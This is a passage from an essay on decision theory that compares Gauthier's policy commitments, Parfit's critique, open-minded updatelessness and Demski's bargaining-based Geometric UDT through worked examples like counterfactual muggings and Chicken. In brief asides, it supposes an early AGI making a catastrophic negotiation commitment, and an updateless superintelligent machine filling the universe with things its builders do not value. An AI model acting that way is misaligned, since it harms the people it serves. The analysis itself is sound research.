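Gauthier relaxed his condition for commitments that form part of a policy. For example, a firm may have a policy of retaliating whenever competitors cut prices. The firm should retaliate even when doing so loses money, as long as it is better off with the policy than without it. However, no policy can justify a threat if the harm from carrying it out would outweigh all the policy's benefits.

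This changes whether an agent should pay Omega when there are several games. An agent whose policy of paying has already won it one $10,000 prize can pay $100 on each of a hundred losing tosses before the policy has cost more than it has earned. An agent that loses its first toss but expects one more game also pays, because it values the policy at −$100 + $4,950 = $4,850. If the policy is to keep any commitment that was worthwhile beforehand, an agent that this policy once saved from the desert should pay Omega even in a single game. The refusal in the table therefore depends on treating the mugging as a separate commitment.

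Derek Parfit attacked this reliance on past benefits. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, distinguishes three conditions under which Gauthier might say that it is rational to act on a disposition. If the agent acquired each disposition for one case alone, they give these verdicts:

| It is rational to act on a disposition if | Driver, in town | Failed threat | Omega, after tails |
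|---|---|---|---|
| One reasonably expected that acquiring it would make one's life go better | Pay | Carry it out | Pay |
| One still has reason to think that acquiring it made one's life go better | Pay | Do not | Refuse |
| One has reason to think that having it now makes one's life go better | Keep the money | Do not | Refuse |

Only the condition in the middle row treats the driver and Omega differently. To challenge it, Parfit imagines two people on a desert island. One keeps threatening to set off a bomb in order to enslave the other, who responds by becoming disposed to ignore all threats. One day, when rescuers have just landed on the beach, the bomber demands a coconut and threatens to blow them both up. Suppose the disposition once saved the second person's life. Acquiring it has then made that person's life go better overall, even if they die now, so the middle condition requires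 them to refuse the coconut and die. It is hard to see why a past benefit should require anyone to die when rescuers have already arrived.

Parfit concludes that a disposition can be worth having even though acting on it is irrational. In another of his examples, a man facing an armed robber takes a drag that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but it does not follow that burning his own manuscripts while drugged is rational. The drug case is more of a problem for a theory that approves of every act resulting from a useful disposition than for *Assure and Threaten*, where an agent keeps its commitments by deliberating. But the coconut case applies directly to commitments that are part of a policy.

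### Commitments that hold with some probability

An agent might also compromise by keeping its commitment only some of the time. Monetary economists study something similar under the names "quasi-commitment" and "loose commitment". In their models, a central bank announces a plan for future policy, but in each period it has a known probability of dropping the plan and choosing a new one. The public accounts for this probability when forming expectations.

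Suppose that an agent in the mugging pays with probability x after tails, and that Omega awards the prize on heads with the same probability. Before the toss, the agent's expected gain is

½xb − ½xc = x(b − c)/2

At the usual stakes, committing to pay with probability x has an expected value of $4,950x before the coin toss, so an agent that pays half the time expects $2,475. Because the value is linear in x, it is highest at one end of the range. Full commitment is best if the prize exceeds the payment, no commitment is best if the prize is smaller, and every x is equally good if the two are equal. After tails, the value of the commitment is −$100x, so the best x is 0. A partial commitment is therefore never the single best choice, either before the toss or after tails.

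Discounting the excluded world does not change this. With a discount weight of λ, the value after tails is x(λb − c)/2, which is still linear in x, so the discount determines whether x = 0 or x = 1 is better but never favours a value in between. A probabilistic commitment also produces different behaviour from a discount. For a $101 prize, an agent with a λ of one half refuses to pay, while an agent that pays half the time gains 25 cents on average. For a $10,000 prize, the discounting agent always pays and expects twice as much as the agent that pays half the time.

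Partial commitment could be worthwhile if Omega instead awarded the full prize to anyone at least 50 percent likely to pay. Paying exactly half the time would then be worth $5,000 − $25 = $4,975, which is $25 more than always paying. In Nesov's game, however, a commitment that holds only with some probability makes sense only for an agent with too little self-control to commit more firmly.

### Expected value and reasons for acting

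An advocate of updateless choice can object that Gauthier's condition gives up expected value, because even an updating agent would bind itself to pay before the toss. A reader of *Two Types of Updatelessness* therefore argued that an AI would soon replace any theory under which it would refuse to pay. Demski replied that updatelessness may be impossible to combine with uncertainty about mathematics, and that we may have to find another way to get what we wanted from a stable theory. This reply is weaker when Omega tosses an ordinary coin, because the agent then knows exactly what it is giving up.

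The more direct reply is that a reason for acting must be a reason for the person who acts. Someone who has seen tails can say that paying would have been a good bet, but cannot name anything they have gained or will gain by it. Gauthier accepts the resulting loss and concedes that no account of reasons can guarantee that a person's life will go best as judged from every point in time.

This reply is also a problem for Gauthier's advice to the traveller. Once in town, the traveller will gain nothing further by paying, and Parfit would say that the earlier benefit gives them no reason to pay now. To treat the two cases differently, Gauthier has to hold that having benefited from a commitment can be a reason to honour it, but that merely having had a chance to benefit cannot. This distinction has some appeal for promises between people, since breaking one's word after receiving help looks like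 taking advantage of someone. But Gauthier cannot defend his rule this way, because he sets morality aside.

He could argue instead that a traveller who was going to refuse would not be in town. This argument works only if the driver never makes mistakes. If she sometimes does, a traveller who refuses may be one of the people she misjudged.

The condition has a practical advantage when the agent's prior may be wrong. A traveller in town can see that the commitment has paid off, and needs only a rough idea of how the driver would have treated someone who was going to refuse. Someone who pays Omega must trust an earlier estimate of how likely heads was and of what other predictors might have done. An agent with little confidence in those estimates has some reason to honour only the commitments that have already benefited it. An agent that knows the coin was fair and the predictor reliable has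 no such doubt to justify losing an expected $4,950.

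## Revising the prior when new possibilities come to mind

An agent that distrusts its prior could change it, but it is difficult to do this without becoming an updating agent. *Open-minded updatelessness*, a 2023 essay by Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and Sylvester Kollin, allows the agent to revise its prior only when it thinks of a possibility it had never considered, not when it receives ordinary evidence.

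Awareness growth is coming to conceive of a new possibility, as when a player discovers a rule halfway through a board game. Standard updating can't handle this. An agent that has thought of only two hypotheses, and is certain that one of them is true, has no probability left for a third, and no evidence can raise a probability from zero. The agent can't start with a complete list of hypotheses either, because according to *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, no prior can include every possible truth, even in theory. Every updateless agent therefore chooses its plans using a prior that leaves out at least one possible truth.

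Omissions are most dangerous when agents hurry to commit. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and the first to throw away the steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve. Each driver so has a reason to commit before thinking about what might go wrong. Macé and colleagues worry that an early artificial general intelligence could make a catastrophic commitment this way, for instance because it had not thought of ideas of fairness that the other side in a negotiation might hold.

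### How the rule works

Let time 0 be the moment from whose point of view the agent decides to be updateless, and let A be the set of possibilities it is aware of now. P_A is the prior that, by its present judgement, it should have assigned to those possibilities at time 0. Each time A grows, the agent works out a new P_A and adopts the policy π that maximises

Σ_w P_A(w) · U(w, π)

choosing only among policies that fit what it has already done. Macé and colleagues call this version of the rule "ex-ante optimal". Apart from the subscript, the formula is the one that any updateless agent uses. What the agent has observed since time 0 does not affect P_A.

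A "closed-minded" agent keeps its original prior and plan even when it later thinks of new possibilities. It never goes back on a decision, but its plan may turn out to be impossible, for example because a newly discovered rule forbids one of the moves. The agent then needs a substitute, such as the closest plan that the rule permits.

The open-minded rule can settle Nesov's mugging even for someone who had never imagined such a game before Omega appeared. A resolute chooser in this situation has no plan to carry out. An open-minded agent asks what probability it should have assigned at time 0 to a fair coin landing heads, answers one half, and pays. It should also ask whether it ought to have considered the rival predictor, who rewards people for refusing, and how likely that predictor was.

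### Chicken against a predictor

The main example in *Open-minded updatelessness* is a game of Chicken between a driver, Alice, and a predictor who foresees her policy perfectly. The predictor moves first, either daring (driving straight) or swerving, and Alice sees that move before she chooses. She scores 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor dares, and −10 if both dare and crash.

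A normal predictor makes the best response to Alice's policy. It swerves if she would dare regardless, and dares if she would then give way. A crazy predictor dares whatever her policy is. If p is the prior probability that the predictor is crazy, Alice's two main policies compare as follows:

| Alice's policy | Normal predictor | Crazy predictor | Value by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | Swerves, 0 | Dares, −10 | −10p |
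| Swerve if the predictor dares | Dares, −1 | Dares, −1 | −1 |

A standard updateless Alice who has thought of both kinds of predictor swerves if p is above 1/10 and dares if it is below. An updating Alice who has seen the predictor dare compares −1 for swerving with −10 for daring, so she swerves whatever p is. Normal predictors foresee this and dare, so she scores −1 against both kinds.

Now suppose Alice has thought only of normal predictors. She plans always to dare and expects to score 0. Then the predictor dares, which she had thought impossible, and it occurs to her that some predictors might be crazy. A closed-minded Alice dares anyway and crashes. An open-minded Alice asks what p should have been at time 0. If she thinks two hypotheses about an opponent deserve equal weight, she sets p to one half. Daring is then worth −5 and swerving −1, so she swerves.

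| Revised p | Closed-minded | Open-minded | Updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Dares, −0.5 | Dares, −0.5 | Swerves, −1 |
| 0.5 | Dares, −5 | Swerves, −1 | Swerves, −1 |

The first row shows that an open-minded agent is still updateless. If p should have been 0.05, Alice dares even though she knows she will crash. A normal predictor would have swerved for someone like her, so the one approaching must be crazy. She dares anyway because a policy of daring would have won against normal predictors, which she was much more likely to meet. Anyone who finds this absurd is objecting to updateless choice in general, and thinking of new hypotheses does not answer that objection.

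### Keeping the evidence out of the new prior

Alice thought of crazy predictors because she saw a predictor dare, but she has to set p as if she had not seen it. She could easily go wrong by reasoning that a normal predictor would have swerved, so p must be close to 1, and then swerving. But if she reasons like this, normal predictors will foresee it and dare too, so what she saw was not evidence of craziness. If the right prior was 0.05, letting the observation influence p lowers her expected score from −0.5 to −1, which is what an updating agent gets.

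A useful check is whether Alice would have chosen the same p if she had got the idea from a novel. She would have if her procedure for setting priors used only a list of possibilities, regardless of how they came to mind. Macé and colleagues favour something like this, a set of principles for assigning priors to any state of awareness, but they leave open what the principles should be.

Under equal weighting, Alice's decision depends on how many hypotheses she distinguishes. With two, p = 1/2 and she swerves. If she instead distinguishes ten kinds of normal predictor, the crazy kind gets 1/11, daring is worth about −0.91, and she dares. Macé and colleagues call equal weighting unrealistic here and suggest that Alice consider how evolution might shape her opponents' reasoning. That seems more sensible, but her knowledge of evolution comes from experience, so she has to use some evidence to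 set the prior while excluding her evidence about this predictor.

Reverse Bayesianism, a popular principle in the philosophical literature, requires the ratios between the probabilities of the agent's existing hypotheses to stay the same when a new one is added. It doesn't directly constrain the probability of the new hypothesis. This would prevent the evidence from changing the old comparisons, but it would also preserve any mistakes in them. For example, the agent discussed earlier gave the mugger a probability of 0.6 and the rival predictor 0.4. If it thinks of a third possibility, in which its answer makes no difference, and gives that possibility a probability of r, paying is worth 2,970(1 − r) and refusing is worth 4,000(1 − r), so the agent still refuses.

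*Open-minded updatelessness* cites Anna Mahtani, and Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, as arguing that reverse Bayesianism fails as a general rule, because a new possibility can bear on the comparison between old ones. They are surely right about some cases. Someone who thought two suspects equally likely to have committed a burglary might realise that it could have been an inside job, and that only one of them worked in the building. But if awareness growth can change the ratio between any two old probabilities, only the requirement to keep out the evidence distinguishes it from updating.

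Mathematical discoveries make the separation harder still. In the comments on *Open-minded updatelessness*, the commenter who wrote the original post on commitment races doubted that one could remove one's empirical evidence while keeping the results of one's reasoning. One of the proposers replied with the case of an agent that first conceives of a mathematical statement at the moment it learns a proof of it. The rule requires this agent to work out how confident it should have been without the proof, and nobody knows how to do that in general. The proposer regarded this as a problem for every theory that relies on priors over mathematical statements. It is, but this agent would also have to invent a probability that an ordinary updateless agent already has from before the proof.

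### Planting a hypothesis

A normal predictor can take advantage of an open-minded Alice. If it foresees that she will swerve once she has thought of crazy predictors, it dares so that she will think of them. She then scores −1, although the same predictor would have swerved for a closed-minded driver. Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if an adversary does best by increasing the agent's awareness, and the agent's new policy then does worse against that adversary than its earlier policy would have.

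Macé and colleagues define a variant that avoids this. An "unexploitable" open-minded agent revises its plan except where doing so would make it exploitable, and in those cases it keeps to the plans that were acceptable before. In this game it always dares. When p is 1/2, daring gives it an expected score of −5 by its own revised prior, which is 4 less than swerving would give. They prefer the exploitable version because its choices are optimal by the prior the agent now accepts. An agent that had thought of crazy predictors from the beginning and had the same p would also swerve, and normal predictors would take advantage of it too.

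The commitment-races post's author objected that an open-minded agent would give in to threats. When threatened, the agent would learn that some people make and carry out such threats, revise its prior to include them, and yield. Agents would therefore race to commit themselves to alarming strategies so that others would do the same. The reply in the comments on *Open-minded updatelessness* was that this only rewards others for telling the agent things it would have wanted to know beforehand.

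That reply is less convincing when the exploiter chooses which possibilities to mention. Alice may want to hear of both the crazy predictor and the ten kinds of normal one, but the exploiter will tell her only about the crazy one. She then swerves, though she would have dared if she had heard of them all. The proposers agreed that she should reserve some probability in case all her specific hypotheses are wrong. If every new hypothesis had to take its probability from a reserve of 0.08, p could never rise above 1/10 and planting the idea would achieve nothing. But she would then also ignore a real discovery, and she would have fixed the size of the reserve before knowing what it was for.

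Another commenter pointed out that a "crazy" opponent could equally well be an ordinary one who had committed first. In that case p depends on Alice's policy, because more predictors will find it worthwhile to commit to daring if drivers are known to swerve after such a revision. Alice should therefore compare her policies using the value of p that each would produce. Suppose that 2 percent of predictors would commit against drivers who always dare, but half would commit against drivers who swerve. Daring is then worth −0.2, and swerving is still worth −1. An open-minded agent can include this in its calculation only if it has already thought of opponents who respond to its open-mindedness.

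### The mugging repeated every week

Demski's 2024 essay *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* defends a broader version of the idea (UDT stands for "updateless decision theory"). The essay begins with a counterfactual mugging that repeats every week forever. Omega's coin lands tails, and the agent pays $100. Each week after that, Omega asks for another $100 because of the same toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid $10,000 for each week in which it predicted that the agent would pay.

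Under a fixed prior, the policy of paying is worth an expected $4,950 each week, so the agent should pay every time. Over a hundred weeks, the policy has an expected value of $495,000, while the agent that saw tails pays $10,000 in total. Discounting later weeks keeps the total over infinitely many weeks finite without changing the choice in any of them. Demski suspects that many people who would pay at first would feel foolish by the hundredth week, and more so if Omega used a digit of pi instead of a coin.

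One commenter saw no difference between this and a single mugging with a recurring charge. Demski conceded that the story would mostly persuade people who already agreed. It is weak evidence against the prior, since the coin was fair and nothing in the following weeks suggests otherwise. The rule proposed by Macé and colleagues would also have the agent keep paying unless it thought of a new possibility. But the story shows that following a fixed prior can require unlimited sacrifices from the agent that exists, so it is important to know why the prior deserves to be trusted.

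### Where the prior comes from

Decision problems usually stipulate that the agent's prior matches the problem as described. Demski points out that a real agent would have to learn that Omega is honest and accurate, so it needs a broad prior. A broad prior will also include strange worlds, and an updateless agent keeps giving them weight whatever it observes.

Demski's example is Lizard World, whose inhabitants value updating for its own sake and richly reward anyone whose policy is to update. Let q be the prior probability of being there instead of on Earth, and R the reward. A policy of paying Omega on Earth is worth $4,950(1 − q), and a policy of refusing is worth qR. If q is one half, the agent refuses whenever R is above $4,950. If q is one in a thousand, it refuses when R is above about $4.9 million. It still refuses after a lifetime on Earth without seeing a lizard. The rival predictor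 caused the same problem earlier, but here it comes from a world the agent has long since ruled out.

To show what learning would require, Demski defines a condition called Eventual Learning. Let P_t be the agent's beliefs after updating on everything up to time t. At time t the agent chooses policies using P_f(t), where f(t) may lag behind t but must increase without limit, so the agent eventually takes every fact into account.

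Updating with a lag is a cut-off rule whose cut-off date keeps moving forward. With a lag of 52 weeks, the agent pays Omega for the first 52 weeks, at a total cost of $5,200, and then refuses because it has updated on the coin. If Omega tossed a new coin each week, the agent would always pay, because it would not yet have updated on that week's toss. It would still learn from older evidence that Omega keeps its word and that the agent isn't in Lizard World.

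Demski doesn't endorse Eventual Learning as a requirement of rationality, and it seems too crude for revising a prior when new possibilities come to mind. It discards both a fair coin's heads world and Lizard World merely because the evidence against them is old.

### Whether an agent must trust its prior

The essay presents its main argument as a conversation with a defender of fixed priors. The defender says that an updateless agent departs from the best local action only when its prior gives it a good reason. Demski answers that a reason according to the prior need not be a good reason. The defender replies that the agent has nothing better to go by, since its prior is the most accurate description it can give of the world.

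Demski disagrees, because people often trust beliefs that they can't yet state. Alice may think that Bob knows more than she does without knowing what he believes. If she learned Bob's probability for X, she would adopt it, which can be written as P_Alice(X | P_Bob(X) = y) = y. She can trust her own later beliefs in the same way. The defender replies that an ordinary prior can already include this kind of trust, so no special revision is needed. Demski answers that Alice would have to consider every set of beliefs Bob might turn out to have, and her mind may be too small for that.

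Demski thinks limited computing power is not the only reason to revise a prior. Suppose people knew exactly what they valued and could build an updateless AI to pursue it, but were unsure which of two priors was their own. Even if the AI gave the two priors equal weight, one would lead to a catastrophe by the standards of the other. The builders would want the AI to find out which prior was right and then use it. Demski thinks people are in the same position, since they are still working out which prior they endorse.

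The example depends on its assumption about catastrophe. Without it, an updateless AI that gives each prior equal weight can adopt the policy of investigating and then acting on whichever prior proves correct, just as the agent in Dai's urn example responds to each ball. This policy runs into trouble when one prior contains worlds like Lizard World, where the stakes depend on what the AI does even if the other prior is correct. So the argument for revising the prior is no stronger than the case for taking such worlds seriously.

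### The dispute over worlds that reward updating

One commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* doubted that the case was special. An updating agent might believe in a god who never intervenes on Earth but rewards people after death for not eating apples, and would then avoid apples all its life. A reasonable prior would give such gods, and presumably such lizards, very little probability. The commenter thought the real task was the philosophical problem of working out what a reasonable prior is.

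Demski replied that updating agents have defences that updateless ones lack. Evidence can lower the probability of a bad hypothesis, and a designer can correct an agent's estimates of value with feedback. Neither affects the prior probability, which is all an updateless agent uses. A preference for simple hypotheses doesn't clearly exclude the lizards either, since they might reward updating in many worlds, and a rule like that need not mention Earth.

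The first of these defences doesn't work against a god who leaves no traces, so the two kinds of agent are more alike than Demski's reply suggests. But an updating agent can still rule out Lizard World by looking around, whereas an updateless agent can see that it is on Earth and obey the lizards anyway.

Another commenter objected that lizards matter only if they outweigh similar beings who punish updating. Demski agreed that the essay had overstated the problem, but did not expect everything to cancel out. Demski thought that under a broad prior not designed to avoid the problem, worlds that seem delusional to us would probably still influence many of the agent's choices more than its knowledge of its own world did.

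The agent has thought of Lizard World all along, so open-mindedness helps here only if the agent may revise its prior without a new hypothesis. One of the original proposers said in the same discussion that they had meant to allow this, and that reflection on how to set priors could also justify a revision. The agent could then lower q on the grounds that one half was never a reasonable figure, but not on the grounds that it sees no lizards, since that would be updating. The test of the novel applies again, so the agent should be able to defend the new figure to someone who hasn't yet found out which world they are in.

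### Whether the trade-off remains

Another commenter on Demski's essay asked why any such revision should be safe. An agent's conclusions about its own prior are facts about the world like any other, so another agent could punish it for changing its mind. The commenter saw no general way to tell safe revisions from unsafe ones. Demski was willing to assume that such punishment doesn't occur when proving clean results, provided that the theory behaved tolerably where the assumption failed. Demski also suggested accepting Omega's offer only some of the time, so that the agent doesn't sacrifice too much in any branch. The commenter replied that each offer still has to be accepted or refused. Demski's later proposal, which sets the weights of hypotheses by bargaining, takes up the idea of limiting what the agent gives up in any one branch.

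Soto takes a similar view in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*: open-mindedness does not remove the trade-off between adapting to what one learns and keeping the strategic advantages of commitment. Soto thinks it helps to identify partial commitments that look beneficial given present knowledge of game theory, which is itself another prior.

One reply in the comments is that if the agent knows of a specific way in which remaining open-minded could harm it, and gives this enough weight, the open-minded rule can itself recommend that it stop revising. If it knows of none, it would be arbitrary to assume that open-mindedness does more harm than good. This is a fair defence of the rule as a standard for judging plans, but it does not answer Soto's point. If Alice sets p at one half, she accepts a score of −1 against normal predictors, when she could have had 0, to avoid a crash with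 crazy ones. Whether that is a good exchange depends on p, which she had to choose without using what she saw.

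## Choosing a prior by bargaining between hypotheses

Alice's choice in the game of Chicken depended on a probability that she had to set without using what she had seen. Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) is meant to make an agent less dependent on such judgements. The agent divides its prior into hypotheses and treats them as parties to a negotiation, falling back on updating if they fail to agree. It then acts on the weights that a fair agreement would give them. Demski presents this as an explicit model of some ideas from open-minded updatelessness, which *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* defended without giving a concrete rule.

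### Nash bargaining

The rule borrows a solution to bargaining problems that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. Suppose two parties can choose among several agreements, and u₁ and u₂ measure how good an agreement is for each of them. If they fail to agree, they get d₁ and d₂. Among the agreements that leave neither party worse off than this fallback, the Nash solution is the one that maximises

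(u₁ − d₁) · (u₂ − d₂)

For example, two people can divide $100 if they agree on the shares. If they don't agree, the first gets $20 and the second gets nothing. When the first person's share is x, the product of their gains over the fallback is (x − 20)(100 − x), which is highest at x = 60. Each person gets their fallback plus half of the $80 that agreement adds.

The solution doesn't depend on the unit or zero point of either party's utility. Counting the first person's money in cents multiplies every product by 100, which doesn't change their ranking. Adding a constant to someone's utilities changes u and d equally, so the gains stay the same. The rule therefore avoids the zero-point problem that affected the discount.

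Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply the same solution to a person who is unsure which moral theory is true. The theories are the parties, and each gain is raised to the power of the person's credence in the theory. This is equivalent to maximising

Σ_i p_i · log(u_i − d_i)

The logarithm rises most steeply near zero, so an extra unit counts for more when a party has gained little. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt stress that the bargaining is only a metaphor. Nothing would actually happen if two moral theories failed to agree, so somebody has to choose the fallback.

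Economists have also used Nash bargaining where the parties disagree about facts. In *Bargaining over Treatment Choice under Disagreement*, Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo model experts with different priors who update on the same data and then have to agree on one treatment.

### Fair and honest priors

In *Geometric UDT*, the parties are hypotheses H₁, H₂ and so on, which together make up the agent's prior. Let π_b be the policy the agent would follow if it updated. The agent chooses the policy π that maximises

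Π_i (E[U | H_i, π] − E[U | H_i, π_b])

where Π_i means that the gains under all the hypotheses are multiplied together. A variant raises each gain to the power P(H_i), so that more probable hypotheses count for more.

Demski leaves some freedom in how the fallback policy updates. It could follow evidential decision theory or use Thompson sampling, which picks a hypothesis at random in proportion to its updated probability and acts as if it were true. In both cases, a hypothesis gains influence on the fallback as evidence for it grows. The bargain then guarantees that, under each hypothesis, the agent expects to do at least as well as it would by updating.

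If the agent can gain under every hypothesis at once, the policy it chooses is Pareto-optimal. This means that no other policy is better under one hypothesis without being worse under another, since such a policy would have a larger product. When the agent may also choose between policies at random, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum

Σ_i v_i · E[U | H_i, π]

for some weights v_i that are not negative and add up to 1. An ordinary updateless agent maximises the same sum with v_i = P(H_i). The bargaining agent therefore behaves like an updateless agent with a different prior. Demski calls the original probabilities the "honest" prior and the new weights the "fair" prior.

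Let g_i be the gain under H_i at the chosen policy. A small change of policy that alters each gain by Δ_i changes the logarithm of the product by about Σ Δ_i/g_i, and at the maximum no available change can make this sum positive. The fair weights are therefore proportional to 1/g_i, or to P(H_i)/g_i in the variant. A hypothesis under which the agent gains thousands of units gets a much smaller weight than one under which it gains ten, so a hypothesis can't determine the policy just because its gains are large.

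### Puppies and rainbows

In Demski's main example, people are about to build a superintelligent machine. They know they value either puppies or rainbows, and they think both equally likely. Filling the universe with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies, filling it with rainbows is worth 100 if they value rainbows, and either is worth nothing otherwise. Within three seconds of being switched on, the machine can observe enough about people to tell which they value.

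| Policy | Expected utility by the prior |
|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 |
| Make what people turn out to value | 95 |
| Make the other thing | 0 |

An updateless machine would therefore learn what people value and provide it, as an updating machine would.

In the second version, each hypothesis also assigns value to what the machine would have done if the other hypothesis had been true. If people value puppies, they value them in the rainbow world just as much as in their own. Demski credits a forum user, Diffractor, with discovering such hypotheses and naming them "nosy neighbors". A nosy hypothesis can assign value to what happens in the other world even if that world exists only as a detailed simulation or a mathematical description. Someone who cares about patterns in Conway's Game of Life, a simple mathematical system, even when nobody is running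 it, already has such values. Demski is therefore unwilling to give nosy hypotheses a probability of zero.

| Policy | If people value puppies | If people value rainbows | Expected utility by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 180 | 0 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| Make what people turn out to value | 90 | 100 | 95 |
| Make the other thing | 90 | 100 | 95 |

Now the updateless machine always makes rainbows. If people value puppies, it fills the universe with rainbows they consider worthless, even though three seconds of observation would have shown what they value.

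The bargaining rule takes the updating policy as its fallback, which gives the two hypotheses 90 and 100. Let x be the share of its resources that the machine spends on puppies in the puppy world, and y the share it spends on them in the rainbow world. The gains over the fallback are

90(x + y − 1) under the puppy hypothesis, and 100(1 − x − y) under the rainbow hypothesis.

Whenever one of these is positive, the other is negative, so even a mixed policy cannot improve on updating under both hypotheses. The highest product is zero, and the machine reaches it whenever x + y = 1. Updating and making the wrong thing in each world both meet this condition, so the rule selects updating only if the machine breaks ties in favor of the fallback.

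The fair prior doesn't break the tie either. If v is the weight on the puppy hypothesis, updating is an optimal policy only when 90v = 100(1 − v), so v = 10/19, or about 0.526. At that weight, every policy in the table has the same expected utility.

### When both hypotheses can gain

A small change to the example makes trade possible. Suppose both hypotheses are still nosy, but each world is twice as good as the other at producing what the other world's people value. In the puppy world, the machine can make puppies worth 90 or rainbows worth 200, and in the rainbow world it can make rainbows worth 100 or puppies worth 180.

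| Policy | If people value puppies | If people value rainbows |
|---|---|---|
| Make what people turn out to value | 90 | 100 |
| Make the other thing | 180 | 200 |
| Always make puppies | 270 | 0 |
| Always make rainbows | 0 | 300 |

Making the other thing doubles the value under both hypotheses. The gains are 90 and 100, their product is 9,000, and no mixed policy has a higher product. An updateless machine with equal weights chooses the same policy, because that policy's expected utility is 190.

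The two rules give different results if all the rainbow figures are ten times as large. Always making rainbows then has an expected utility of 1,500, compared with 1,090 for the trade, so the updateless machine ignores puppies again. The bargaining machine still trades, because multiplying one party's gains by ten doesn't change which option has the largest product of gains. The trade's gains are 90 for the puppy hypothesis and 1,000 for the rainbow hypothesis, so the fair weight on the puppy hypothesis is (1/90)/(1/90 + 1/1,000), or about 0.92, although the honest prior is one half.

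### The coin as one hypothesis or two

In the counterfactual mugging, an updating agent refuses to pay, so the fallback is worth zero under both heads and tails. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, paying with probability x gains xb under heads and loses xc under tails, where b is the prize and c is the payment. No prize under heads can make up for the loss under tails, so the agent refuses even if Omega offers a billion dollars for a payment of one cent. If the coin is part of a single hypothesis, the agent maximises a single expected gain, x(b − c)/2, and pays whenever the prize exceeds the payment.

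Demski had already noticed in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that an agent who sees tails gets nothing in return for paying, and imagined the payment as part of some larger bargain. A calculation in that essay suggests how an agent might pay only some of the time. In it, Omega makes its offer five times based on one coin toss, and the agent starts with $500. The agent maximises the product of its final wealth if the coin lands heads and its final wealth if it lands tails.

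| Times the agent pays | Wealth after heads | Wealth after tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The best policy is to pay twice, whereas a fixed prior recommends paying all five times. This compromise assumes that the agent would have no money on either side if the bargain failed. If the fallback is updating, the agent would have $500 on both sides. Even the first payment would then leave it worse off after tails, so under the 2025 rule it never pays.

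Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider another fallback, in which each party gets its worst available outcome. In a single mugging, this means no prize after heads and a loss of c after tails. If Omega awards the prize with the same probability x that the agent pays, the product of the parties' gains over the fallback is xb · (1 − x)c. This is highest at x = 1/2 whatever b and c are, so the agent would pay $100 half the time for a prize of $1.

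Ignoring units is an advantage when we can't compare one person's utility with another's. But the agent uses the same utility function to value its money after heads and after tails, so those utilities can be compared. The rule discards that comparison, and with it the reason most people would treat a $10,000 prize differently from a $1 prize.

### The partition as a dial

How far the agent updates therefore depends on how it divides its prior. It is updateless if it has a single hypothesis. As the agent separates more of the possible worlds, it has to avoid losses in more of them, and its policy moves towards updating.

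In a later essay, Demski suggests that the partition should represent the agent's moral uncertainty, its uncertainty about what to care about. An agent might want good outcomes in the real world, whichever world that is. Its moral uncertainty then includes the result of Omega's toss, and it may refuse to pay. An agent that is certain of its values needs only one hypothesis and is fully updateless. If every fact counts as a moral fact, Demski says, the agent should update completely.

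Demski's argument for this proposal starts from the view that an agent is a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, so good advice should not set those decisions against one another. That purpose can be a common uncertainty about values, even if the agent's beliefs change over time. Demski calls this picture incomplete.

Even the finest partition, which treats every possible world as a separate hypothesis, does not always lead to updating. If Parfit's driver never makes a mistake, a policy of paying is better in every possible world, so the bargaining agent pays her, although an updating agent would not. But the agent refuses if she sometimes misjudges people and her mistakes form a separate hypothesis. With this partition, the rule therefore allows little more than the commitments Demski had earlier called all-upside.

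Treating the partition as moral uncertainty also raises the question of which facts are moral. Someone deciding whether Omega's coin toss is a moral fact may have little basis for the decision except whether they want to pay. The proposal expresses that preference precisely but doesn't justify it.

Partitioning the hypotheses by a fact also differs from conditioning on that fact. Suppose the two muggers toss a penny and a dime, and only the penny's result divides the hypotheses.

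| Policy | Gain if the penny lands heads | Gain if the penny lands tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the dime mugger only | $4,950 | $4,950 | 24,502,500 |
| Pay both | $14,950 | $4,850 | 72,507,500 |

The bargaining agent pays both muggers, whereas an agent that conditions on the penny refuses the penny mugger. Under the penny-tails hypothesis, the extra $100 gains nothing, since paying the dime mugger alone would have yielded the full $4,950. The rule allows the payment because this hypothesis is still far above its fallback. If the agent bargained over the penny game alone, it would refuse to pay.

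Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find the same dependence in moral choices and consider it a problem. Nobody can account for every decision they will ever face, so a usable method should give similar answers for a small problem and for a larger one that contains it. They tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of maximising expected moral value.

This dependence also limits the sense in which Demski's agent maximises expected utility. The rule's name comes from Garrabrant's work on "geometric rationality". *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational* describes that work as rejecting the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for maximising expected utility. Demski says the bargaining rule satisfies the axioms. For a fixed set of policies, the rule does behave like an expected utility maximiser with a fair prior, but adding the dime mugger to the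 penny game can change that prior.

### Bargaining between local and global preferences

Garrabrant worked out a more detailed bargain in *Respecting your Local Preferences* (2022). A person wants to save the world and also to play video games, and gives these goals weights of 2/3 and 1/3. The possible worlds are numbered from 1 to 5, and an hour of effort in world i has a chance of success proportional to i. For each i, the person chooses the share of their time, p_i, to spend on saving the world. Neither goal has a positive fallback if bargaining fails.

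If each goal is a single party, the Nash solution maximises

(p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ + 5p₅)^(2/3) · (5 − p₁ − p₂ − p₃ − p₄ − p₅)^(1/3)

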